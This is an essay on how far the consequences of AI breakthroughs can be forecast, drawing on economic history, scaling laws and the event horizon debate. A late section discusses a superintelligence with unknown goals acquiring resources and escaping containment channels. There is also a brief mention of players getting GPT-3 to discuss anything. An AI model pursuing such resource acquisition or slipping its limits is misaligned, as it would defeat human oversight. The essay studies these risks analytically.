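# How predictable are the consequences of breakthroughs in AI?

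## What has to be predicted, and who doubts that it can be

A breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advance that lets AI systems do a wide class of tasks they could not do before. Its consequences are the changes that follow outside the laboratory, in people's work and income, in how governments and armies act, and in daily life. Economists, engineers, philosophers and professional forecasters all try to predict these consequences, but some of them doubt that anyone can. They think that even someone who knew exactly what the AI systems of 2035 could do would be unable to tell us much about the world of 2035.

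### Capability, adoption, effect

People disagree partly because they are predicting different things under the same name. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, divides AI's movement from the laboratory into society into three stages. The first is capability, when a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the ability has become part of widely used products and ways of working. The third is societal transformation, which begins once the ability measurably shifts productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance of power between states.

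Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The stages can be decades apart. In American manufacturing, productivity across whole sectors rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a tool is much less than full adoption, which includes reorganising work around it. Some effects skip the middle stage, since a dangerous capability can do harm while very few people have it.

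In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the forecasts depended greatly on the question. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The RAND team thinks the second question covers deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap, but it also lists the same 69 years as an effect of wording. Both probably contribute, and a planner who sees only one of the dates can't tell whether deployment or wording affected it.

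Effects can also be direct or indirect. Direct effects come from using a capability. For example, a hospital that drafts its letters with an AI system pays for fewer hours of typing. Indirect effects come from how people and institutions respond, as when medical schools change what they teach or a legislature makes the hospital liable for what the letters contain. The printing press made books cheap, which a perceptive person at the time could have predicted. The economist Tyler Cowen also counts the Wars of Religion among its results in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), but those came after many intervening responses and would have been harder to predict.

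### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A forecaster may face risk, uncertainty or ignorance. Under risk, she knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with dice or, approximately, an insurer's table of deaths by age. Under uncertainty, she can list the outcomes but has no good grounds for assigning probabilities. For example, a given parliament either will or will not ban AI from hiring decisions by 2030, but there is no long run of similar cases from which to calculate the odds. Under ignorance, her list omits the outcome that actually occurs. Forecasts of AI's direct effects mostly involve uncertainty, while forecasts of its indirect effects come closer to ignorance. When informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that should produce them or the list of outcomes, the situation is usually called deep uncertainty.

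Some statements about the future are still better than others. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) treats predictability as a matter of degree. The future is somewhat predictable if a forecaster can rule out even one scenario, or show that one probability distribution is less reasonable than another. Predictability also need not decrease as we look further ahead. A traveller might be anywhere along her route after an hour, yet we may know quite well that she will have arrived after five. Bostrom also thinks it is somewhat easier to foresee which capabilities humanity will eventually have than how it will use them. As long as research continues, physical law largely determines what people can build, while the uses depend on laws, culture, individual choices, chance and the order in which inventions arrive.

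Sarma and colleagues grade the available signals in a way that fits this. They call the trends in computing power and investment highly robust, and give a low grade to forecasts of output and jobs, where they see no consensus across disciplines. (Exact dates for AGI get the same low grade, and the grades concern how consistent and independent the signals are, which is a different thing from accuracy.)

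The standard test of a forecaster is calibration. Of all the events to which she gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen; if only half do, she is overconfident. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, and AGI, if it comes, will arrive only once. A good record on short, precisely worded questions may not carry over to forecasts about AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, already lists an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems. If that proof or a later one stands as a solution, the result will favour the first group over the second by 81 to 30, or less than three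 to one, which is weak evidence about whose probabilities to trust on jobs or politics.

### How errors multiply

Forecasts of an economic effect often multiply several estimates together, which multiplies their errors too. Suppose an economist thinks that AI systems can do tasks that take up 30% of a country's working time, that firms will use them for a third of those tasks, and that each use saves a fifth of the time. Multiplying these gives a saving of 2% of all working time (0.30 × 1/3 × 0.20). Suppose also that, for each of the three figures, she is 90% sure the true value lies between a third of her estimate and three times it.

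If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because all three would seldom miss badly in the same direction. Errors in a product add as logarithms, and for independent errors the combined logarithm is the square root of the sum of the squares. Here that is √3 × ln 3, or about 1.90, which corresponds to a factor of about 6.7, so the forecast runs from 0.3% to 13%. If the errors all point the same way, the factors multiply to 27, and the forecast runs from 0.07%, too small to notice in the national statistics, to 54%, which would transform the country.

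There is reason to expect something between the two, because a system more capable than expected is probably also easier to adopt and saves more per use. Some of the people Sarma and colleagues survey expect very capable systems to solve the problems of their own deployment. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 (on the logarithmic scale), the combined factor is about 15. Errors can also offset one another, which narrows the range. For example, a capability that frightens the public may lead to laws that slow its adoption.

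The range widens further over time. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains from better chips (1.5), larger spending (2.5) and more efficient algorithms (3) to get 11-fold yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). They round this down to 10 and warn that the uncertainty compounds too. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, but fivefold growth would multiply it by about 10 million, so a twofold error in the yearly rate becomes a roughly thousandfold error after a decade.

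This arithmetic deals with uncertainty. It works only if the economist has picked the right factors and AI saves time wherever firms use it. The resulting range does not account for ignorance, meaning effects that nobody thought to include among the factors.

### Two claims, and who holds them

Doubts about predicting the consequences of AI breakthroughs take a weak or a strong form. The weak claim is that nobody can foresee the details and timing, such as which occupations will shrink, which states will gain, and in what year. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee even the direction or size of the consequences, so there are no grounds for saying whether AGI would leave most people richer or poorer, or whether it would matter more than the smartphone did. One well-founded limit on direction or size is enough to refute the strong claim, but no number of such limits would refute the weak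 one.

Cowen comes closest to the strong claim. He argues in Marginal Revolution that no one at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of what would follow, and that no one today can foresee the medium- or long-term results of AI. His answer is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. But he does not quite hold the strong claim, because he has views about the size and direction of AI's effects. He is confident that AI will be transformational, and he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably.

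Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replies to this step. It argues that if we have no idea what will happen, we can't conclude that it will be fine. The past record helps only if we know which record to use. A hundred or so major inventions have not killed humanity, but on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species of human ancestor arose and, by the post's account, wiped out the one before. Counting scenarios fails too, because anyone can make extinction look improbable by splitting the harmless futures into smaller pieces. These objections seem right, but the post then proposes that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. That rule also depends on how we divide the futures, since extinction, lasting prosperity and no great change cannot each have a probability of 50%.

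(Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "These objections" should open "These objections are hard to escape, but the post then proposes".)

A milder view, which combines the weak claim with a limit on size, holds that the effects will be large but hard to predict. In *The Future of Humanity*, a shorter essay with the same title, Bostrom calls the impacts of coming technologies on human lives hard to predict, but says it "seems a safe bet" that there will be such impacts.

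Others think the effects will be large and broadly foreseeable. Genewein and colleagues make a fairly definite forecast, though they begin by calling both the pace of technology and its effects on society unpredictable. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that today's systems can do would become a cheap commodity, whatever happens to more advanced systems. They call some degree of this highly plausible even if their estimates are wrong by several powers of ten, but they leave the effect on jobs open because predicting it requires further assumptions. The weak claim does not contradict this forecast, which is about direction.

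A last group expects gradual change, perhaps no larger than what the internet brought, and slow enough for societies to adapt to. Its members need less foresight than anyone else because they expect to see the effects as they arrive and respond to them. But Sarma and colleagues note that capabilities might advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy outside changes slowly, in which case people watching the statistics would have little warning.

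### A dispute about history

Why do informed people spread out so widely? Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society turns on views of history more than on technical facts. They sort the disputants into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak variant. (These labels describe attitudes to whether and how far one can forecast a transformation, and do not line up with the weak and strong claims about consequences.)

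Strong transformationalists hold that the transformation is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that any single technology grows along an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off, but argues that each curve is followed by a steeper one, so that technology as a whole grows exponentially. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was more confident that a technological "singularity" would come than about how it would come. Weak transformationalists discuss how likely the transformation is. Bostrom says it depends on whether current trends continue and whether superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, is feasible.

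Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but with different curves. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, thinks the supposed exponentials are the middle stretches of S-curves. This method has failed at least once. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but American use is now about 92%. Strong skeptics distrust long-range forecasting altogether, or think it a poor use of effort. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's impact to ten years.

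Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement between the camps to three questions that they say science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what time frame prediction makes sense, and whether innovation grows faster than the bottlenecks that limit it. They describe three possible worlds in answer to the last question. In stagnation, bottlenecks grow faster than innovations; in a steady state, the two keep pace; and in the singularity world, each innovation makes the next one easier. They argue that a transformationalist must give favourable answers to all three questions, and that a strong transformationalist must be certain of those answers.

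That burden is lighter than Fisher and Severini make it. A system that does an accountant's work changes accountancy whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent, and automating most office work just once would transform society without endless exponential growth. Technical facts have also moved the debate more than their thesis suggests. They report Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour will mostly replicate it. But by 2026 Genewein and colleagues could list faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that a computer can check. These results are hard to reconcile with mere replication. Even the contest between innovations and bottlenecks can be partly measured. One study that Fisher and Severini cite estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

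Their thesis holds up better for the later stages. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. A mathematical proof shows what a system can do, but it doesn't help predict whether the system's spread will resemble that of electricity, the internet or nothing before it. That prediction depends on which precedent one trusts.

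## Why the uses of an invention are hard to foresee

The people who best understood electricity, radio, the laser and the computer, the usual precedents for AI, were often wrong about what these inventions were for. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg doubts that we will get much better at this. He argues that once an invention works, people start asking what it is good for, what else has to exist before it is useful, and who will pay for it. This contradicts Joseph Schumpeter's older and very influential view that the big uncertainties end once an entrepreneur has an invention working, after which imitators only have to copy it. For the early laser and computer, Rosenberg prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty".

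### What the inventors did not know

New technologies usually arrive in a primitive state, and their eventual uses depend on improvements that nobody has made yet. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, had 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room more than 100 feet long, and needed all of its tubes to work at once. Before 1950 most people in the field thought that a few computers would meet the whole world's needs, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg argues that Watson was roughly right about machines like ENIAC but didn't account for the long run of improvements that made computers small, cheap, reliable and vastly faster.

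Experts can misjudge even a simple physical quantity. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed just over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, nearly 40 times less than the committee had thought possible.

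An invention may also be of little use until a different invention comes along. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled that the patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent it. They saw little use for it in the telephone business because light waves had never mattered to communications. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, but not in a form that could carry telephone calls, so the lawyers would have had to forecast better fibre to value the laser correctly. Once fibre could carry calls, the laser transformed the industry. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at a time, the first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

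People also tend to picture a new system as an addition to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they expected railways to feed traffic to the canals, running only where the ground was unsuitable for a canal. In 1915, the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company similarly expected the wireless telephone to serve mainly places where nobody could string a wire. A whole new system is hard to imagine because so many of its parts have to change together. Cheaper electricity generation, for example, does little for customers until someone also improves the lines that carry the power.

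Many inventions begin by solving one narrow problem and then spread to industries the inventor knew nothing about. Eighteenth-century engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Later improvements let it power textile and iron mills, and then trains and ships. Before the Civil War, Americans used steam engines more for transport than for manufacturing, and later in the nineteenth century power stations used them to generate electricity. The computer spread in the same way. Rosenberg thinks it has changed commercial aviation at least as much as the industry's own research has, through its use in designing wings, reserving seats, training pilots and choosing routes that save fuel.

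Even when a technology works well, somebody has to notice what people want from it. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected shipping lines, newspapers and navies to use it to send private messages over long distances. For that purpose, it was a defect that anyone could listen in. A future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for broadcasting, the Sunday sermon. But David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with no technical education, imagined news and music in every home, and after the First World War he made it happen as head of the radio company RCA.

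Rosenberg adds that we know very little about how these sources of uncertainty are related. For example, the need for complementary inventions might keep a new technology within the old system, or it might eventually lead to a new one. Makers of older technologies also respond to new competition. Some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after the iron steamship had appeared, and labour-saving machinery cut their crews by two-thirds.

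In a reply printed with Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr adds a source of uncertainty that Rosenberg leaves out, resistance to new technology. Hostile neighbours burned down the workshops of Barthélemy Thimonnier, who invented a sewing machine in France, and John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for looms in England, and drove both men away. An inventor today has to ask whether a regulator will approve and whether somebody will sue. Resistance is especially relevant to indirect effects, since institutions that welcome a technology can later turn against it.

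### How electricity changed the factory

American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reconstructs this history from the writings of engineers and manufacturers of the time.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power between floors and down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The network turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped.

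Electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883. For about a decade, most manufacturers who bought motors put them where the steam engine had been and left the shafts, belts and layout alone. In the 1890s some adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This let a manager shut down a single department, or put a workshop in a wing that the old shafts could not easily have reached. A few firms gave every machine its own motor. This arrangement, called unit drive, became the most common only around the 1920s.

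A forecaster in the 1890s might well have greatly underestimated the benefits of electricity by counting only the obvious one, cheaper power. Group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but fuel usually made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was worth at most about 0.75% of total cost (0.25 × 3%).

The larger benefit came from getting rid of the shafts. Managers could now arrange machines in the order the work followed, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Overhead cranes could travel through the space the belts had filled, and workers could bring portable power tools to a heavy piece instead of moving it. The rooms were cleaner and better lit, and a firm could add a department without halting production elsewhere. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers, who often found that output had risen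 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The figures may be high because these early adopters were reporting on their own decisions, but even a fifth of that gain would have been several times the saving on coal.

The full gain took so long to arrive because a firm had to redesign its factory to get it. Owners of sound buildings did not want to scrap them, so the early adopters were mainly new industries building their first plants. Machine tools still came with pulleys for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive. Unit drive also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. Power from the utilities became cheap and widely available only with the steam turbine and large central stations, and the utilities' generating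 capacity overtook industry's around 1914.

Rosenberg writes that 25% of US factories used electric power in 1910 and 75% in 1930, but these look like shares of power capacity rather than of factories. Atack and Bateman's table of historical statistics, *Power in manufacturing*, lists the capacity of factory motors as 4.6 million horsepower in 1909 and 33.8 million in 1929. These are 25% and 78% of Devine's totals for all the power that drove machinery.

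The gains in productivity appeared about 40 years after the first dynamos. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, such as electricity, rather than separate inventions in individual industries.

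David and Wright attribute the American productivity growth of the 1920s partly to changes in immigration and wages. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became more selective and kept their workers for longer, which suited the new factories. To predict this growth in 1900, even an expert on electric motors would have had to foresee the immigration laws. In Britain, which built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yearly productivity growth in manufacturing rose only from 0.6% before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright think that American schools and management explain part of the difference.

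### Solow's remark about computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared this puzzle with the slow start of electricity, and Rosenberg agrees with the comparison. An office that puts a computer on every desk but keeps its old procedures is like a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor but keeps the old drive shafts. Rosenberg dates the modern computer from the microprocessor of 1970, so it was only about 25 years old when he wrote, and he suggests that its great economic benefits might still lie ahead.

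Luc Soete, an economist who also replied to Rosenberg, was growing suspicious of this reasoning. He asked whether anything more than faith supports the idea that computers must take 40 years to raise productivity because electricity did. He offered other explanations for the missing gains. The statistics might not count improvements in information goods and services, and the high interest rates of the 1980s might have pushed firms towards research with quick returns.

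David and Wright accept that computers in the late 1980s were about as far along as factory electrification had been at the start of the twentieth century. They think the comparison shows that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow, or when. By the end of the 1990s, economists were arguing over whether computers had produced a "new economy" in the United States. The comparison is a weak forecasting tool because it is consistent with any number of years without gains. It would become a real forecast only if its supporters named in advance the changes in working methods that should come before the gains, and a date by which they would give up waiting.

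### Did anybody foresee it?

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and he deliberately chose technologies that turned out to matter a great deal. In a sample of successes, anyone who predicted a small effect was wrong by definition, and people who expected too much of a failed invention never appear. Mokyr supplies some of these missing cases. People imagining the 1990s fifty years earlier expected space travel to be common, and Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* described a world in which machines had made labour redundant.

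Soete suspects a further bias, since historians may be drawn to inventions whose effects surprised everyone. He would like a more complete list of the major technologies of the past two centuries. Ideally, it would also include what people predicted for each one at the time, even for inventions that did what their makers intended. Rosenberg's stories show that capable people with money at stake can misjudge an invention badly, but they can't show how often this happens.

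The history of aircraft landing gear suggests that the future of lesser inventions is also hard to foresee. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) describes how American aircraft designers of the 1930s chose between two known designs, retractable wheels and fixed wheels inside streamlined covers. John Northrop used the covers from 1931 to 1934 because wind-tunnel tests showed that they cut drag almost as much as retraction did. Then planes became faster, which favoured retraction, and in 1940 a rubber ring developed for car brakes stopped leaks in the mechanism that raised the wheels. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who studied the episode, concluded that the designers had not foreseen the outcome, even though they had only a few options and tested them carefully.

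Sarnoff, however, did foresee broadcasting. This may show only that when enough people guess, someone is likely to be right. If 100 people each make a different guess about a new technology, and each guess has an independent 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A historian can then usually find a visionary, although nobody could have picked him out beforehand. Sarnoff could also help make his prediction come true, since he ran a radio company. And RCA, the company he had led, was later one of the American pioneers of the video recorder that gave up before there was a usable product.

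The video recorder is better evidence that foresight is possible. Some American and Japanese developers saw that households might buy it. According to Rosenberg, the Japanese firms differed from the American ones mainly in their confidence that they could make it cheap and good enough, which came from their manufacturing experience. Their forecast therefore had a basis that others could have checked at the time.

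Some electrical engineers also had good reasons for their predictions. Devine reports that at a meeting in 1895, one speaker said the power saved by motors mattered very little compared with their other advantages, and another expected electric cranes to transform the handling of materials. By 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. These people had seen early installations, and they were right about the direction of change 15 to 25 years before it appeared in the productivity figures. They were less accurate about the timing, since the change Dunn expected soon took about two decades.

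It may be even easier to foresee that an invention will matter. Rosenberg retells a story about Michael Faraday, who discovered how to generate electricity with a moving magnet. When a sceptical member of parliament asked what the discovery was good for, Faraday is said to have answered that he did not know, but was certain that the politician would one day tax it. If Faraday did say this, he correctly predicted that his discovery would be important without predicting how it would be used. Rosenberg's argument therefore gives much more support to the weak claim, that nobody can foresee the details and timing of an invention's effects, than to the strong claim, that nobody can foresee even their direction and size.

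### AI models and their unknown abilities

Soete also points out that uncertainty differs between fields. Research on new drugs involves much trial and error, while computer chips have improved fairly steadily, a trend engineers call Moore's law. Large AI models seem to combine the two. Their general performance improves about as regularly as that of chips, but finding out what a particular model can be used for is more like testing a drug.

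*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described this combination early on. The predictable part is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the kind of data it trains on. If developers increase the computing power, the data and the size of the model together, the loss falls along a power law, L = aC^−b, where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same fraction. If b were 0.05, the fraction would be about 0.89. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a much larger model before it pays to train one, which makes the investment less risky.

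Particular abilities improved more abruptly. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. On a broad test of knowledge where guessing would score 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, but the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than on average over a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what the loss measures, so performance on it can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly.

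Some of this abruptness could come from the scoring. Suppose three models of increasing size get each digit of a three-digit answer right 20%, 43% and 93% of the time, and that the errors are independent. They will get the whole answer right about 0.8%, 8% and 80% of the time, because all three digits have to be correct (0.2³, 0.43³ and 0.93³). The per-digit rates are invented, but they reproduce the reported scores while rising much more evenly. The largest GPT-3 was also more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so a gradual rise between the two would have looked like a jump. If so, a researcher who had counted correct digits and tested models of intermediate size might have seen the improvement coming.

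But she could have done this only if she had thought to test addition. A general-purpose model accepts any text, so its developers may not learn about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. Measuring known tasks better does not help much with tasks nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues found that language models worked better as simple recommendation systems as they grew larger, even with very little data from that field. They also recount that the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found ways to make it talk about anything.

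The measurements come from models of 2022 and earlier, all far weaker than those of 2026, so they do not show how accurately a developer today could predict a particular ability. The problem of the missing tasks depends less on the age of the models, because it comes from selling one system for every purpose.

The steam engine was built to solve one problem, and people found other uses for it over the following century. Companies, by contrast, release a general-purpose AI model without knowing most of its uses and leave millions of customers to look for them. So many people trying things at once will probably find the direct uses, including harmful ones, much faster than engineers found uses for the laser. But they will mostly find uses that fit their present jobs. Factories first used electric motors in a similar way, putting them where the steam engine had been, and the large gains came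 only after firms rebuilt the factories around the motors.

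## Arguments that some consequences cannot be predicted in principle

The patent lawyers who saw no use for the laser might have done better with more imagination or some knowledge of glass fibre. But some philosophers and scientists argue that no human forecaster, however clever and well informed, could predict certain facts about the future. Four such arguments bear on AI. They are based on the limits of human intelligence, discoveries that nobody has made yet, the growth of small errors, and the way people react to forecasts.

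### Predicting an agent smarter than oneself

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI theory encyclopedia Arbital, opens with the novelist Vernor Vinge's account of trying to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails once a story contains minds greater than the author's.

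He later applied this conclusion to the real future. According to Fisher and Severini, in 1983 he published the first statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. He gave his reasons in a paper for a NASA symposium (Vinge 1993). Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. He thought that minds able to do this much faster still would create a world as different from the human past as ours is from the world of the lower animals, and that we would have to discard our old models. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. He did not think speed alone would be enough, since he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

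People now call this the event horizon thesis, after the boundary around a black hole that no light escapes. It holds that humans cannot foresee what follows the arrival of superintelligence. The usual argument for it runs:

1. Anyone who could predict every choice of a superintelligence could make the same choices herself.
2. She would then perform as well as the superintelligence.
3. No human can perform that well.
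4. So no human can predict its every choice.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses chess as an example. If you always knew where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was about to move, you could play at least as well as it did by making that move yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its moves, at least without a computer's help, to build a program that played better than they did.

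This argument seems sound, but its conclusion is modest. It shows only that a beginner cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, and many forced moves are still predictable. It also applies only where the agent can do better than the person predicting it. An ordinary adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not surprise her with a stronger move. More importantly, the conclusion is about choices, while the event horizon thesis is about consequences. The conclusion supports the thesis only if we assume that someone who cannot predict an agent's choices cannot predict their results either.

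The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky denies this in *Belief in Intelligence*. He could not predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known chess player, and his guesses would have been the same for any ordinary grandmaster. But he could predict that Kasparov would beat the grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but she is confident enough of arriving to have booked the flight. She reasons from what her friend wants and his ability to get it, rather than working forward from the present as an astronomer does with the planets.

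The Elo rating system in chess quantifies this. A player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 0.5 for equally rated players, about 0.76 with a 200-point advantage, 0.91 with 400 points and 0.99 with 800 points. A spectator who cannot predict any of the moves can therefore still expect a player with an 800-point advantage to score about 99 points in 100 games. A wider rating gap makes the result easier for the weaker player to predict, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to predict.

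You can be confident about how a chess game will end without being able to predict the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each option, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has seen something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it has probably blundered. Your expectations about the outcome depend on what you know about how each player chooses its moves, which the probabilities you assigned don't capture.

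Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought this was unremarkable. One pointed out that a room with its thermostat set to 20°C will stay at about 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many guests arrive. The example supports the reply and extends it beyond intelligence, because wherever something corrects deviations from a target, we can predict the result without predicting the corrections.

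Chess is an unusually favourable case, however, because a rating summarises many past games under fixed rules, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence running an economy. The formula also gives equally rated players an expected score of 0.5. If several superintelligent systems of similar ability compete, knowing that they are all far more capable than humans will not help us predict which will win.

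### What remains when the goals are unknown

The visitor can predict her arrival because she knows her friend wants her to catch the flight. If he might be a kidnapper, his excellent driving means she will probably end up wherever he wants, which could be anywhere.

Even then, some predictions are possible. Arbital gives the example of explorers who find a giant alien machine. They could recognise metal pipes as a durable way of holding a shape, and superconducting cables as an efficient way of moving electricity, without knowing what the electricity was for. Almost any ambitious goal requires energy, materials and information, so we may know more about a superintelligence's intermediate steps than about its aims. If its actions have repeatedly produced the same result, we might also guess that the result is a goal and expect more of it.

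These predictions suggest that an unrestrained superintelligence would have large effects. They are less informative about whether those effects would be good for people. A system gathering energy to cure diseases might look the same for some time as one gathering it to make paper clips.

Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict every consequence either, because many of the effects we care about would be side effects. The airport passenger can't predict which streets her friend will help to congest. If someone told a superintelligence to maximise a company's profits, we could predict that the company would probably become rich, but we could predict almost nothing about the water supply of people living nearby. This gap in Yudkowsky's reply matters a good deal because the consequences of AI breakthroughs are mostly unintended.

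Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a system's unpredictability depends on the domain in which it acts. A beginner cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might play, but she knows that it won't knock over the board. If a superintelligence could act only through a few channels that people understood, they could put limits on its effects without understanding its thoughts. An agent that acts freely in the world has no fixed set of possible actions, or at least none whose limits we know.

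### Hanson and other critics of Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Hanson's own contribution attacks the comparison on which much of the event horizon thesis rests, that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The comparison puts all minds on one scale and assumes that each is opaque to those well below it. Hanson replies that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to lack abstract thought of any kind. Humans have general language, logic and a theory of computation, and we already reason about minds quite unlike our own. Groups of people also understand and manage things that no individual in them does. He therefore expects a fog that thickens gradually with distance, as it always has, and sees no reason for a wall. (He also doubts that greater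 intelligence would make progress accelerate without limit, an argument about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.)

Hanson is probably right that we could understand such a future, but understanding something is easier than predicting it. A student can follow a proof that she could never have found, and years after a superintelligence acted, we might come to understand everything it did. His answer is a better reason to doubt that the future would be permanently incomprehensible than to think anyone could describe it beforehand.

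Nick Bostrom, another contributor, separates three ideas that people combine under the word "singularity": very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability. He accepts that the first two might happen without the third. If the future were completely unpredictable, trying to steer events would be pointless, because nobody could say that any action today made a good outcome more likely. Bostrom does not think we are in that position, because the people who build the first superintelligence will choose its goals unless they make a serious mistake. A forecaster might therefore list the few goals that influential people are likely to have and ask what world each would produce. He adds that it may be hard to work out what some of these worlds would physically look like, such as one that maximised pleasure. His exception for mistakes is also large, since people who worry about unknown goals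 are mostly worried about such mistakes.

The physicist Michael Nielsen treats predictability as a matter of degree, as Bostrom does in *The Future of Humanity*. He finds it ridiculous to claim that we should consider every possible future after superintelligence equally likely. Physics already rules out some of them, since no AI will send a signal faster than light if relativity is right. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems take impractically long on any computer, including a quantum computer. But Nielsen is unsure whether we can say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

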